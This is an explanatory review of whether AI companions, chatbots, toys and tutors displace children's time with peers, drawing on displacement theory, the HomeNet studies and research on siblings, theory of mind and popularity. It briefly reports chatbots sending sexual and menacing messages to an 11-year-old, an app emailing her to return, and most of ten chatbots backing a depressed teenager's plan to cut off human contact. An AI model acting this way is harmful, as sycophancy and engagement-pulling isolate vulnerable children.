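# Do AI companions and tutors displace children's time with other children? The evidence and its consequences for design

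## What displacement means and which AI systems are involved

In research on children and media, displacement means that one activity reduces another. Since television arrived, parents and researchers have worried that screen time might replace hours a child would otherwise have spent playing, reading or talking, and the worry later spread to mobile apps and social media. It now extends to AI that converses, including chatbots, voice assistants, robots, toys and tutoring programs. Many of these now run on language models, which produce fluent text in reply to whatever a person types or says. Children also learn from one another how to share feelings, settle quarrels and guess what somebody else is thinking, so a child who spends time with a machine instead might miss some of that learning. In this narrower sense, displacement means that AI use reduces a child's dealings with peers, meaning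 other children of about the same age and standing. Parents, teachers and siblings matter to social development too, but they are not peers.

One case shows both the fear of displacement and how hard it is to judge. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Her daughter was unraveling, and she didn't know why* (2025), a reprint of a Washington Post story, describes a girl who had been athletic, sociable with her friends and close to her family. In the summer after fifth grade she grew quiet, spent more and more time shut in her room and did not want to play outside. Her mother then found logs of her conversations with AI characters. The online magazine Futurism, which summarised the story, gives the girl's age as 11 and the app as Character.AI, where users create characters or talk to existing ones. Character.AI had emailed her several times, encouraging her to "jump back in".

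The chatbot may have drawn her away from her friends, or something else may have made her withdraw and the chatbot may have filled evenings that were already empty. Internet Matters, a British online-safety organisation, reports in *Understanding and safeguarding children's use of AI chatbots* that some children say they use chatbots for company because they have no one else to talk to. Some of the messages in the girl's logs were also sexual and menacing, which could distress even a child who still saw her friends every day.

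### The four steps

An eleven-year-old with few friends might talk to a chatbot for an hour every day after school. This would harm her social development through displacement only if four claims, called the four steps here, were all true.

1. Children use AI socially in amounts that matter. An hour a day might; one homework question a week would not.
2. That use reduces dealings with peers. If the hour comes out of television, the girl has lost no company.
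3. Dealings with peers build empathy and social cognition (the ability to read other people). If she would learn as much from her parents and brothers, fewer friends would still be a loss, but not a loss of these abilities.
4. AI does not supply the same learning. If talking to a chatbot taught her as much about other minds as talking to a friend, the swap would cost her nothing on this score.

Each step in the argument needs its own evidence. Proof that children need friends, for example, does not show whether chatbots cause them to lose any.

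AI use can displace children's interactions with their peers in two ways. Time displacement means that it takes up hours they used to spend together, as when a girl talks to a chatbot from four to five instead of going to a neighbour's house. Functional displacement means that it takes over a purpose those interactions served. The girl may see her neighbour as often as before, but she tells the chatbot about a quarrel, a secret or a bad mark, so the two girls have less to confide in each other. A diary of how she spends her day would show only the time displacement.

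Phones also take up time, but a call or message involves another person. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) points out that a companion app can hold someone's social attention without involving anyone else, so the people around the user lose company too. A child who never uses a chatbot could therefore still have fewer classmates to play with.

People use "displacement" to mean different things. *What Parents Can See* (2026), which compares Reddit forums for parents and for teenagers, found that both groups raised social displacement about equally often, but that parents mostly meant a child who no longer talked to them. Displacement can also be a concern even if chatbots don't replace friends altogether. In Children and Screens' *AI Companions and Kids*, a speaker from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, calls full replacement alarmist and probably unrealistic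 for most teenagers, and asks instead which skills might fail to develop when artificial relationships are available during a critical stage of growing up.

Each kind of study tests only part of this. A survey of how often children talk to chatbots addresses only step 1. To test step 2, researchers have to track children's time with friends as well as their time with AI. Research on step 3 is much older than chatbots and includes observations of siblings and of isolated children, and experiments in which researchers set up group activities and measure empathy afterwards. For step 4, researchers can have some children talk to a machine and others to a person, and compare how the children behave and what they learn. Classroom trials of AI tutors mostly measure school results, and they provide evidence about displacement only if researchers also recorded whether pupils kept working with each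 other.

### The systems

An AI companion is a chatbot made for, or used for, company, friendship or emotional support. Definitions differ on whether a chatbot counts because of its maker's purpose, how people use it or what it can do. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) defines companions by purpose, as systems designed to sustain a social relationship through personalisation, memory and emotionally responsive talk. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of American teenagers, also counts ChatGPT or Claude when a teenager uses them as companions. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations, while New York's law also refers to keeping the user's history and starting unprompted exchanges, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding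 the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Because definitions differ, two surveys can report very different totals even if children behave the same way. In the apps that everyone counts as companions, such as Character.AI and Replika, users choose or design a character. Replika's users can also pick the type of relationship, according to a California Legislature analysis of SB 243.

General chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, answer questions and do tasks on almost any subject. Children also use them for friendship and advice, although Internet Matters' *Me, myself & AI* (2025) notes that many popular ones were not designed for that.

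Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri respond to spoken requests, mostly for information, music or timers. *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, a state law in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, exempts stand-alone speakers that neither sustain a relationship with the user nor tend to draw emotional responses from them. Fewer devices may qualify as manufacturers put language models into their speakers.

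A social robot is a physical machine that interacts with people through speech, gaze or gesture. Children meet these robots mostly in schools, clinics and laboratories.

AI toys let children have open-ended conversations while they play. *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) describes two children, aged 5 and 6, who named a talking stuffed toy Gremmy, tied a bow round its ear and put it to bed beside their other stuffed animals. When the battery ran out, the toy said to find a charger, and the younger child searched the house without being prompted to ask an adult.

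An AI tutor teaches one learner at a time and adapts to the learner's answers. Older tutors follow rules that programmers wrote for a single subject, such as algebra, while newer ones can hold a conversation.

Three features of an AI system matter more for displacement than its underlying technology. A system that starts conversations, or calls the child back to them, competes more actively for the child's time than one that waits for the child to begin. A system that presents itself as a friend is more likely to substitute for one. If other children can join in, using the system may itself be time with peers, as it was for the two children with Gremmy.

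| System | Who usually starts the talk | Does it present itself as a friend? | Can other children join in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | The child, though some apps also send messages | Usually, or as a partner or fictional character | Seldom; most use is private |
| General chatbot | The child | Not by default, but it can play the part on request | Around a shared screen |
| Voice assistant | The child, with a wake word | Usually not | Yes, anyone within earshot |
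| Social robot | Either | Often | Yes, if it can follow several speakers |
| AI toy | Either | Often | Yes |
| AI tutor | The program, by setting tasks | Seldom | Usually not, unless pupils share a screen |

These are typical cases. A single design change, such as making a toy ask for a second player, would move a product to a different place in the table.

### Empathy, social cognition and theory of mind

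Empathy has two parts, and a person can have one without the other. Affective empathy is sharing another person's feeling, as when a child tears up because a friend is crying. Cognitive empathy is knowing what the other person feels. A skilled bully may have plenty of cognitive empathy and little affective empathy.

Theory of mind is the understanding that other people have beliefs and wishes that may differ from one's own, and that their beliefs may be false. Suppose Maya leaves her ball in the shed and goes home, and her brother then moves it to the garage. A child who understands that beliefs can be false predicts that Maya will look in the shed. A younger child often says the garage, because that is where the ball is. Social cognition is the broader set of abilities people use to read and predict others' feelings, beliefs and intentions.

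Researchers test each of these differently. A programme that raises scores on a questionnaire about caring for others may not improve scores on false-belief tasks, so it matters which one a study measured.

### How to read the studies

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two things go together across a group, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose a survey finds r = −0.10 between children's hours with chatbots and their hours with friends, and hours with friends have a standard deviation (roughly, a child's typical distance from the average) of 5 hours a week. We would expect a child whose chatbot use is one standard deviation above average to spend half an hour a week less than average with friends. The correlation doesn't establish the cause. Chatbots may crowd out friends, lonely children may seek out chatbots, or a move to a new town may lead to both more chatbot use and less time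 with friends.

A panel study, in which researchers question the same people more than once, helps establish the order of events. Researchers can check whether children who used chatbots heavily in September had less contact with friends by June than their September contact would predict, and whether having few friends in September predicted more chatbot use by June. But a family's move to a new town in October could still distort the results, because it could change both chatbot use and contact with friends and would not show up in the September answers.

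In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants to groups at random, so the groups differ at the start only by chance. In a cluster randomised trial, they assign whole schools or classes. This design suits the study of displacement well because children affect one another. If half a class gets a chatbot, the other half may lose some of their playmates' attention, and comparing the two halves would miss that loss.

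To see how to read an effect size, suppose a trial includes 20 schools with 50 pupils each. Ten schools, chosen at random, run cooperative games for a term, and the other ten carry on as usual. Afterwards, the average score on an empathy test is 53 in the schools with games and 50 in the others, with a standard deviation of 10. The effect size d is the difference in standard deviations, (53 − 50) / 10 = 0.3. A typical pupil from the schools with games would score higher than about 62% of pupils in the other schools. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

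The trial has 1,000 pupils but only 20 schools, and pupils at the same school resemble each other. If 5% of the variation in scores lies between schools, the 1,000 pupils provide about as much information as 290 independently sampled ones, since 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.05) ≈ 290. The range of plausible values for d (the 95% confidence interval) then runs from roughly 0.07 to 0.53. Ignoring the grouping by school would give a range of 0.18 to 0.42, which is much too narrow.

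It also matters what the comparison group did. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) identifies a four-week randomised trial and a twelve-month panel as the strongest early studies on whether AI companions replace human company, but notes that neither had a comparison group without AI. If everyone in a trial gets a chatbot, researchers can compare the chatbots but cannot tell how people would have fared without one. Some experiments with children use no working AI, and a hidden researcher supplies the machine's answers. These experiments show how children treat something they believe is a machine, but they are weaker evidence of what a commercial device would do.

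### How much of the literature concerns relationships

Shah and Murphy-Reuter, writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, report that only 5.26% of current published research explored AI's effects on relationship formation and attachment. The figure comes from the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, where Murphy-Reuter works, and covers only the Lab's review of more than 30 policy briefs, white papers and reports from 2020 to 2025. According to the Lab's *Developing Actionable AI Guidelines for Early Childhood*, the project aimed to give product designers usable guidance for children aged two to six.

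Digital Wellness Lab's *AI in Early Childhood* breaks down the topics covered in a set of policy and advocacy papers. Ethical deployment (privacy, bias and safety) made up 65.79% of the coverage, child development 19.3%, AI literacy 9.65%, and relationship formation and attachment 5.26%. These add up to 100%, so they are shares of the coverage, not percentages of studies. The smallest whole numbers that produce all four shares are 75, 22, 11 and 6 out of 114, which would mean six coded items in the relationship category.

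The review is fair evidence that organisations writing guidance on children and AI had paid little attention to relationships by 2025, but it is a poor guide to how many experiments or surveys existed. It also predates the studies of AI companions that appeared in 2026. The 5.26% refers to children's bonds with AI characters, not with other children. Any passages about peers would more likely fall under child development, which groups social effects with emotional and cognitive ones.

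## Theories of what children learn from peers and how technology could displace it

Jean Piaget, Harry Stack Sullivan and Lev Vygotsky, all writing before 1960, made the classic arguments that children learn things from peers that adults don't teach them. They described different lessons, learned at different ages, and the learning Vygotsky described doesn't strictly require another child.

### Why other children might teach what adults do not

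The Swiss psychologist Piaget asked children about lies, punishments and fair shares, and studied how they played marbles. In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), he distinguished two kinds of relationship. Under constraint, one person sets the rules and the other obeys out of respect for authority, as a small child obeys a parent. In cooperation, neither can command the other, so they have to persuade each other or compromise.

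Suppose two eight-year-olds disagree about whether a marble crossed the line. Neither has authority over the other, so each has to work out how the other sees it and find a reason the other will accept. If they can't agree, the game ends. If a father settles the dispute for them, neither child has to think about the other's view.

Piaget thought this was how children learn to judge people by what they meant. The younger children he interviewed treated an untruth as a lie deserving punishment even if the speaker had made an honest mistake. Until about seven or eight, they called fair whatever adults prescribed. From about eight to eleven they put equality first, and from eleven or twelve they made allowances, for instance by favouring younger children. Six-year-olds told him that hitting back was naughty, though they did it all the time, while ten-year-olds thought it fair. One ten-year-old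 boy preferred forgiveness, because "there is no end" to revenge.

In *From Marbles to Instant Messenger* (2002), the educational psychologist Richard De Lisi applies the idea to sharing. A boy who shares his toys only because his mother insists will probably stop when she leaves the room. If he offers a toy unprompted, sees his friend's delight and is later offered a toy in return, he has his own reason to share again.

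Piaget's interviews are good evidence that children's judgments change with age, but they can't show that other children cause the change, because so much else changes between six and twelve. His case against parents is even weaker. He conceded that systematic research was lacking, and relied on novels, memoirs and his impressions of families on Sunday-evening trains. He also acknowledged that an adult who deals with a child on equal terms has an enormous influence. His theory therefore attributes the change to equal relationships, which a child finds most easily with other children.

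Sullivan, an American psychiatrist, argued that between about eight and twelve a child wants one close friend of the same age and sex, whom he called a chum. Children have playmates before that, but their interest in them is largely self-centred. Sudo (須藤) explains in a Japanese article on chumship that a chum's satisfaction and security come to matter as much as the child's own. Sullivan saw this as the beginning of love, and thought that someone who missed it might go on seeing other people only as sources of satisfaction or frustration. *The Importance of Friends*, in Psychiatric Times, describes how a child learns what to do to make the chum happy and gains a sense of being worth something.

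If Sullivan was right, functional displacement would matter most between the ages of eight and twelve, because a child who confides in a chatbot could spend every break with classmates and still have no chum. However, Sullivan based his account on his experience as a clinician, and people who consult a psychiatrist are not representative of everyone who lacked a close friend.

The Soviet psychologist Vygotsky (1933) argued in a lecture that pretend play starts at about three, when children begin to have lasting wishes that they can't satisfy at once, such as riding a horse or being in their mother's place. Pretending brings rules with it, since a girl who plays mother to a doll has to behave as mothers do. In an example he took from the psychologist James Sully, two sisters, aged five and seven, decided to play at being sisters. They dressed alike and walked about holding hands, and the elder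 kept explaining which things were theirs and which were other people's. In ordinary life, neither had thought about how a sister behaves.

Vygotsky used Piaget's distinction to explain that such rules differ from "sit quietly at the table" because the child has helped to make them. But the girl with the doll has no partner, and Vygotsky said it was easy to get a child to play this way with its own mother. His theory therefore supports pretend play more than it supports playing with peers. On this view, an AI toy that takes a part in a game of shops might do no harm, but one that supplies the story and decides what the shopkeeper may do would take over the inventing and rule-making from the child.

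### How a new technology could change time with friends

Time displacement theory starts from the fact that a day has a fixed number of hours, so a new activity must take time from others. Suppose a boy has four free hours after school and spends one with friends, two watching videos and one on everything else. If he starts talking to a chatbot for an hour a day and cuts every activity in proportion, he loses 15 minutes with his friends. If the whole hour comes out of the videos, he loses no time with his friends. The theory sets an upper limit on the loss, but measuring the actual loss requires a record of what he gave up.

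Under functional displacement, a child who takes up a new technology would probably drop the activity that served the same purpose. A chatbot that explains fractions would replace the textbook, or perhaps a phone call to a classmate.

Under the stimulation hypothesis, technology increases children's contact with each other. Teenagers who message each other in the evening may find it easier to arrange to meet on Saturday. A chatbot could increase contact only indirectly, for example by helping a girl work out what to say to a friend after a quarrel, or by giving two children something to play with together.

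The other two theories concern who benefits. The compensation theory holds that people who are shy or poorly supported gain most, because the technology gives them something they can't find nearby. According to the "rich get richer" theory, sociable people gain most because they already have friends and the skills to use a new way of reaching them. The people who use the technology most aren't necessarily those who benefit most, so lonely children could be the heaviest users of AI companions and still get the least from them.

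### The Internet Paradox and its reversal

In 1995 and 1996, a project called HomeNet gave Pittsburgh families a computer and an Internet connection. Software recorded how much each person used the Internet, and participants filled in questionnaires before they started and again in 1997. *Internet Paradox* (Kraut, Patterson and colleagues, 1998) reported on 169 people in 73 households during their first one to two years online. Those who used the Internet more went on to talk less with their families, have smaller social circles and feel lonelier and more depressed. The paradox was that they had used it mainly to communicate, which normally benefits people. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, everyone involved had expected a very positive report, but the news was instead of the "Negative Potential of Heavy Internet Use".

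The team surveyed the families again in February 1998. In *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (2001), Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues analysed the 208 people who had completed at least two of the three surveys, controlling for how lonely, stressed or sociable each had been at the previous survey. Of the six harms in the first study, only the increase in stress still appeared over the longer period. Heavier use was associated with an increase in depressive symptoms over the first 12 to 18 months and a decrease after that. The link between heavier use and loneliness disappeared after the first period.

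They also recruited a new sample of people who had recently bought a computer or a television, and surveyed them three times over a year from February 1998. The chapter gives 446 participants; the published article, *Internet Paradox Revisited*, gives 406. This time heavier users gained larger social circles, more trust in people and more face-to-face contact with family and friends. Television watching was the only home activity that declined overall, so on these figures the Internet displaced some television but not time with other people. Almost all of the decline in television was among adults.

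The average effects masked differences between users that favoured the "rich get richer" account. Extraverts who used the Internet more became less lonely and gained self-esteem, while introverts who used it more became lonelier and lost self-esteem. As the compensation account predicts, people with weaker social support were slightly more likely to visit chat rooms and look for new people online (r = −0.11 between support and this kind of use). But contrary to that account, those with more support gained more in family communication from being online.

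The second study also has weaknesses. The researchers planned a randomised experiment, offering free Internet service to half the households that bought a computer and $225 to the other half. But within six months 84% of the households offered money had Internet access anyway, compared with 94% of those offered free service, so the researchers merged the two groups. Any attempt to keep a group of teenagers away from chatbots for a year will face the same difficulty. Internet use was also self-reported, and where the researchers could check it against logged sessions, the two correlated at only 0.55 and 0.42. The survey included nobody aged ten or under, so it provides little evidence about young children.

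The first result may have faded because the Internet itself changed. When the HomeNet families went online, few of their friends and relatives were there, and the families started with strong social ties that Internet use could disrupt. Between 1995 and 1998 the number of Americans with Internet access at home more than quadrupled, and email became a way to reach people they already knew. The families had also had time to get used to the Internet, and a follow-up of the same people can't separate the two explanations. Kiesler and colleagues leaned towards the change in the Internet because their new sample, which was online in the later period, also did well.

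The history is a good reason to distrust results from anyone's first few months with a new product, but it doesn't show that the worry about AI companions will fade in the same way. The most likely explanation for the reversal is that email became more useful for friendship as more of a user's friends got it. That doesn't apply to AI companions, because a companion app doesn't connect its user to other people. Time with AI companions could still turn out to be harmless, but for a different reason.

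### Partners who need nothing

With a chatbot, a child could also have plenty of conversation and lose only the hard parts, a possibility these theories leave out.

Among the experts in Children and Screens' advice to parents, the psychologist Anne Maheux and the psychiatrist Andrew Clark make the argument most directly. A friend who has had a bad day wants comfort, one who loses every game will eventually refuse to play, and one whose feelings are hurt may stay away until somebody apologises. A chatbot has no needs, tends to agree, and will be there tomorrow whatever the child says to it, so the child gets no practice in comforting, giving way or making up. Clark says that children in these relationships don't get the chance to be empathic and supportive themselves. This is close to Piaget's reasoning that nobody has to compromise when an adult commands and a child obeys, except that with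 a companion app the child gives the commands.

The concern that chatbots harm children's social development combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a child learns less about other people from an hour with a chatbot than from an hour with a friend. This harms her only if she would otherwise have spent that hour with a friend. The second is that chatbots change what children expect of other people. Maheux warns that young people may come to believe that friends, partners and parents should be agreeable and never disagree with them. If so, a child could be worse off without losing any time with friends, since she would bring those expectations to her friendships. A laboratory experiment on sycophancy, with college-age adults or children, could test the second claim without measuring displacement.

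Chatbots don't always agree with users. Clark posed as a troubled teenager with ten of them and proposed a series of bad ideas. Nine of the ten supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month with no human contact, but only four backed dropping out of high school and three backed dating an older teacher. The test was small, with one invented teenager and ten products, and models have changed since. Still, the chatbots most often supported the proposal that would cut the teenager off from other people, which is the one they should resist if displacement is the worry.

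Çeri and Yılmaz (2026) argue in *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction* that in real reciprocity each person's feelings change in response to the other's, while an AI system can produce a fitting reply without having feelings. They add that predictable, controllable replies give a child little experience of social complexity. Developers could address the second point without the first by programming a chatbot to disagree, ask for a turn and act hurt when insulted. A child might learn something from dealing with it, since children also judge other people's feelings from what they can see and hear. Developers would find it harder to build in consequences, because a child who insults a friend may have nobody to sit with at lunch, while one who insults a chatbot can close the app or start a new conversation. It is unclear whether children learn to repair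 relationships from the other's behaviour or from having something to lose, and much of the argument depends on the answer. Çeri and Yılmaz acknowledge that several of their sources concern older children and that the mechanisms may work differently in children under five.

A common reply is that children can use AI to practise. A boy who is afraid to ask to join a game could rehearse repeatedly with a chatbot that never laughs at him. Maheux accepts that this makes sense for some young people, but says the benefit is lost unless they go on to use the skills with people. Çeri and Yılmaz say AI supports contact with people when its use is limited in time and aimed at a particular skill, with a teacher, clinician or parent helping to direct it. They also want the system to be predictable, though they blame that same predictability for teaching children too little about social life. Both points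 about predictability can be right, because a beginner may need a partner that behaves the same way every time and later need to stop relying on it.

The case for letting friendless children use chatbots is harder to dismiss. A girl with nobody to talk to loses no company by talking to a chatbot, and she may gain some comfort. In *Artificial Intelligence Connectedness*, Fu and Zhao (2026) argue that a teenager working out who she is wants to be understood without judgment, and that the bond she feels with an AI is psychologically real even though only she can care. Their framework is untested. Maheux worries about a loop in which an anxious child avoids people, finds the chatbot easier, and grows more anxious for lack of practice. Clark says he sees something like this in his patients, who become absorbed in AI and then struggle to use their skills with people, though a psychiatrist will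 mostly meet the children for whom it went badly. If the loop occurs, a friendless child could lose friendships she would otherwise have made.

Children also meet refusal and conflict at home, as when a brother cheats at cards or a mother has a bad day. Piaget's remarks about adults who practise reciprocity allow that children can learn from this. But family relationships are usually unequal. De Lisi classes relationships with parents, and many with older children, as based on constraint, and Piaget found that younger children let an older child's authority outweigh equal treatment. After a quarrel, a child also has to win back a friend but still lives with a sibling. Even so, losing some time with peers should matter less for a child with a sibling close in age than for an only child, and studies of siblings can test this.

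Children do not always learn from their peers. De Lisi notes that when two pupils work together, one may do the thinking while the other copies, and that the one who copies might be better off working alone. An hour with a chatbot should be compared with what children actually do together, which is sometimes watching the same video in silence.

The theories differ most clearly over three things that researchers can measure.

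| Theory | Who uses AI most | Time with friends | Later social skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time displacement | Children with the most unsupervised free time | Falls as AI hours rise, if the hours come from friends | Lower among the heaviest users |
| Functional displacement | Children who want company or someone to confide in | Hours may hold steady while confiding falls | Weaker in close friendship |
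| Stimulation | Children who use AI with friends, or to plan for seeing them | Rises or stays the same | The same or better |
| Compensation | Lonely and shy children | Rises for them, if practice carries over | Lonely children gain most |
| The rich get richer | Either group | Rises for sociable children, falls for lonely ones | The gap between them widens |
| Partner without friction | Children who find people difficult | May not change | Weaker at compromise, comforting and making up |

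## Observational studies of peers, siblings and isolation

Step 3 is the claim that interacting with peers builds empathy and social cognition. Psychologists have studied it by comparing children who have many siblings with children who have few, asking whole classes whom they like to play with, and testing children isolated by lockdowns, deafness or institutions. Most of the results are correlations because researchers could not randomly assign siblings or friends.

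### The false-belief task

Most of this research relies on one kind of test. Its best-known form is the puzzle about Maya's ball, in which somebody moves an object while its owner is away. Scott, Nguyentran and Sullivan (2024), in *The COVID-19 pandemic and social cognitive outcomes in early childhood*, acted it out with two containers and two puppets. Piggy owned the toy, and Doggy moved it.

The same children also saw a crayon box and said what they thought was in it. The experimenter showed them that it held Band-Aids, then asked what they had thought was inside when they first saw it and what a puppet who had never looked inside would think. A child who doesn't yet understand false beliefs tends to answer "Band-Aids" to both questions, although she said "crayons" a minute earlier. Both tests also checked that the child had followed events. If she couldn't say where the toy was now, or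 what the box really held, she scored zero on that task whatever she said about the puppet.

A child who guessed between two containers would be right half the time. Young preschoolers do worse, because they keep pointing to where the toy really is. *Meta-analysis of theory-of-mind development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled the early research and found that children go from below chance to above chance during the preschool years, in various countries and on many variants of the false-belief task. American children usually begin to pass between four and five.

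Psychologists still disagree about what a wrong answer means. Scott and colleagues also used an easier picture-book version, in which a boy takes his sister's apple away, so the child doesn't have to ignore an apple she can see. In earlier studies, children passed this version at two and a half. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021), in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, tested 230 children aged three to six. They argue that the usual task partly measures the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of setting aside what you know when you judge what somebody else knows. Once they removed that difficulty, the younger children passed as often as the older ones. Devine and Hughes, in *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, pooled 102 studies of 9,994 children and found that false-belief scores were moderately linked to executive function,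 the ability to hold a rule in mind and resist the first answer that comes.

If one group of children passes the standard task more often than another, the reason may be better language or self-control, so the stronger studies measure those too. Most children pass by six, so the task can't distinguish tactful eight-year-olds from tactless ones. It also doesn't test affective empathy.

### Brothers and sisters

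For many small children, a sibling a year or two older is the nearest thing to a peer. Perner, Ruffman and Leekam (1994) reported that three- and four-year-olds did better on false-belief tasks the more siblings they had. Ruffman, Perner and colleagues then pooled data on 444 English and Japanese children in *Older (but not younger) siblings facilitate false belief understanding* and found that only older siblings helped. Success rose steadily with the number of older siblings, but only among children older than about three years and two months. The older siblings' sex made no difference, and having older siblings gave no advantage on a separate task about how we come to know things.

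The largest synthesis, Devine and Hughes's (2018) *Family Correlates of False Belief Understanding in Early Childhood*, combined 93 studies of children aged three to seven. It examined four features of the family: parents' socioeconomic status (education and income), the number of siblings, how often parents talked about thoughts and feelings, and "mind-mindedness", parents' tendency to treat the child as somebody with thoughts of her own. All four had modest links with false-belief understanding, and the links remained after allowing for children's verbal ability. *Does Parental Mind‐Mindedness Account for Cross‐Cultural Differences in Preschoolers’ Theory of Mind?* gives a correlation of about r = 0.20 for both socioeconomic status and number of siblings, which means that the number of siblings can account for about 4% of the variance in false-belief understanding.

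The sibling result is more interesting than its size suggests. Children from large families usually do slightly worse on tests of language and general ability, so a general advantage at home would not explain why they do better on this one. The other family links are easier to doubt. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo points out in WSHU's *Early Family Life May Be Tied To 'Mind-Reading' Ability* (2016) that most of the children were biologically related to their parents, so parents who talk a lot about other people's thoughts may also have passed on genes that make those thoughts easier to understand.

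*A Reciprocal and Dynamic Development Model for the Effects of Siblings* (Hou, Gong and colleagues, 2020) traces two explanations of how siblings affect development to Vygotsky and Piaget. On the apprenticeship account, older siblings teach younger ones because they know more about people and can explain it. On the age-threshold account, siblings help when both are children because they play, bargain and fight on roughly equal terms, which babies are unable to do and teenagers are mostly unwilling to do. The first account predicts that older siblings help most, as Ruffman and colleagues found. The second predicts that siblings close in age help most, and Devine and Hughes found a larger benefit from siblings of similar age than from older ones.

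Only the age-threshold account makes siblings a good guide to peers, and the evidence doesn't fit it neatly either. Paine, Pearce and colleagues (2018), in *Late, but not early, arriving younger siblings foster firstborns’ understanding*, gave 229 seven-year-olds a harder puzzle. In terms of Maya's ball, suppose she saw through the window that her brother had moved it, but he doesn't know that she saw. Where does he think she will look? Children with younger siblings did better than children without them, which the apprenticeship account doesn't predict. But those whose sibling had arrived early had no advantage, even though a sibling closer in age should make a better playmate. One guess is that the new baby took up their parents' time just when they were learning to talk about thoughts and feelings.

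Some studies in Hou and colleagues' review found no difference between only children and children with siblings, which has led researchers to look at what siblings do together. In one study, children who cooperated more with their mother and older sibling at 33 months did better on false-belief and perspective-taking tasks seven months later. Pretend play also predicted success on these tasks. Among three- to five-year-olds, those who argued with a sibling by mentioning what the sibling wanted or felt did better than those who only pressed their own wishes or hit out. However, a child has to understand her brother's wishes before she can argue from them, so the understanding may have come first. Children seldom learned much from quarrels if their parents mostly responded by scolding or threatening.

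### Popularity and kindness

If children develop theory of mind through peers, or if it helps them get on with peers, those who have more of it should be better liked. Slaughter and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory of Mind and Peer Popularity*, combined 20 studies of 2,096 children aged from two years and eight months to ten years, and found a correlation of 0.19 between theory of mind and popularity. The popularity scores came from ratings by classmates and teachers, according to Slaughter's university, the University of Queensland. Imuta, Henry and colleagues, in *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood*, combined 76 studies of 6,432 children aged two to twelve, and found the same correlation between theory of mind and prosocial behaviour, such as helping, sharing and comforting.

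If theory of mind and popularity have a correlation of 0.19 and both follow a bell curve, then the child with the better theory of mind will also be the more popular in about 56% of randomly chosen pairs of classmates (1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation). If the two were unrelated, the figure would be 50%.

| What goes with better theory of mind | Source | r | How often the child with the better score also comes out ahead on this |
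|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity, all children | Slaughter and colleagues | 0.19 | 56% |
| Popularity, girls | Slaughter and colleagues | 0.30 | 60% |
| Popularity, boys | Slaughter and colleagues | 0.12 | 54% |
| Being liked | Slaughter and colleagues | 0.23 | 57% |
| Not being rejected | Slaughter and colleagues | 0.13 | 54% |
| Kind behaviour | Imuta and colleagues | 0.19 | 56% |

Newer data are less consistent. Osterhaus, D'Urso and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind, Self-Perceptions, and Peer Popularity in Middle Childhood*, gave 229 German children aged five to eight a basic theory-of-mind scale and 18 harder measures, and asked each child to name the three classmates they most liked to play with. None of the scores correlated with popularity. A sample of that size would detect a true correlation of 0.19 about four times out of five, so this is mild evidence that the link is weaker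 at these ages or depends on the measure. Among 127 Canadian pupils aged ten to twelve, the correlation was 0.22, but they took a different test, in which they explained ambiguous scenes, such as two girls in a playground walking towards a new girl who wonders what they want. The effects of age and test therefore cannot be separated.

These studies measured each child only once, so a correlation could mean that friends help children develop understanding, that understanding helps children make friends, or that talkative, confident children tend to have both.

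### Whether friends or understanding come first

*Peer Relations and the Understanding of Faux Pas* (Banerjee, Watling and Caputi, 2010) followed 210 pupils at seven primary schools in a British city for two years. At the start, 72 were about six and 138 were about nine. Because the standard task is too easy at these ages, the researchers used stories about social blunders. In one, a character calls a painting awful without realising that the boy he is talking to painted it. The child has to say whether somebody said something they shouldn't have, what it was, how the other character feels, whether the speaker meant to upset him, and whether the speaker knew who had painted it. A sixth question checks that the child followed the story. A child must answer all six questions correctly to pass a story, and would do so by guessing about once in 64 attempts.

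To measure standing among classmates, the researchers showed each child a class photograph on a computer and asked them to click on three classmates they would really like to play with and three they really wouldn't. The children repeated all the measures one and two years later. The researchers could then test whether being disliked one year predicted a worse score the next, allowing for the child's vocabulary and score in the first year, and whether a poor score predicted being more disliked later.

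Peer rejection and test scores each predicted the other, at different ages. Children whom more classmates rejected at seven had lower scores at eight than their earlier scores would predict, and the same held between nine and ten. In the other direction, a good score at nine predicted being better liked at ten, and a poor score at ten predicted more rejection at eleven. Rejected children fell behind mainly on the basic questions, such as spotting the insult and saying how the other child felt. Understanding that the speaker had given the insult unknowingly and unintentionally affected a child's later popularity. A child who takes every clumsy remark as a deliberate insult is likely to react badly, and her classmates may come to avoid her.

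Liking showed a different pattern from rejection, in that the most popular children learned no faster than those in the middle. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a child may get enough practice as long as other children don't actively shut her out. If they are right, a popular ten-year-old who gives up one afternoon a week with friends for a chatbot would lose little of this kind of understanding, while one whom classmates already avoid could lose a good deal.

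The study is the best evidence in this literature that peers matter after the preschool years, but it is limited. Of the 16 links across time that the researchers tested, four were significant. Chance alone would produce about one at the usual 5% threshold, so some of the four are probably real, but the exact ages may not hold up in another sample. The researchers also measured how much classmates disliked a child, not how much time the child spent with them, and a rejected child may still spend every break among other children. The study couldn't separate aggressive children, withdrawn children and children with one loyal friend, who may each learn differently.

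In adolescence, the links in both directions are weaker still. *Bidirectional Associations of Prosocial Behavior with Peer Acceptance and Rejection in Adolescence* reports on teenagers surveyed three times. Kinder teenagers met slightly less rejection later on (β = −0.09 and −0.11, where β is the expected change in the outcome, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation of the predictor). Rejected teenagers became very slightly less kind between the first and second surveys (β = −0.06) and very slightly kinder between the second and third (β = 0.06). Because the effect of rejection on kindness is so small and changes sign from one year to the next, it is safest to treat it as zero.

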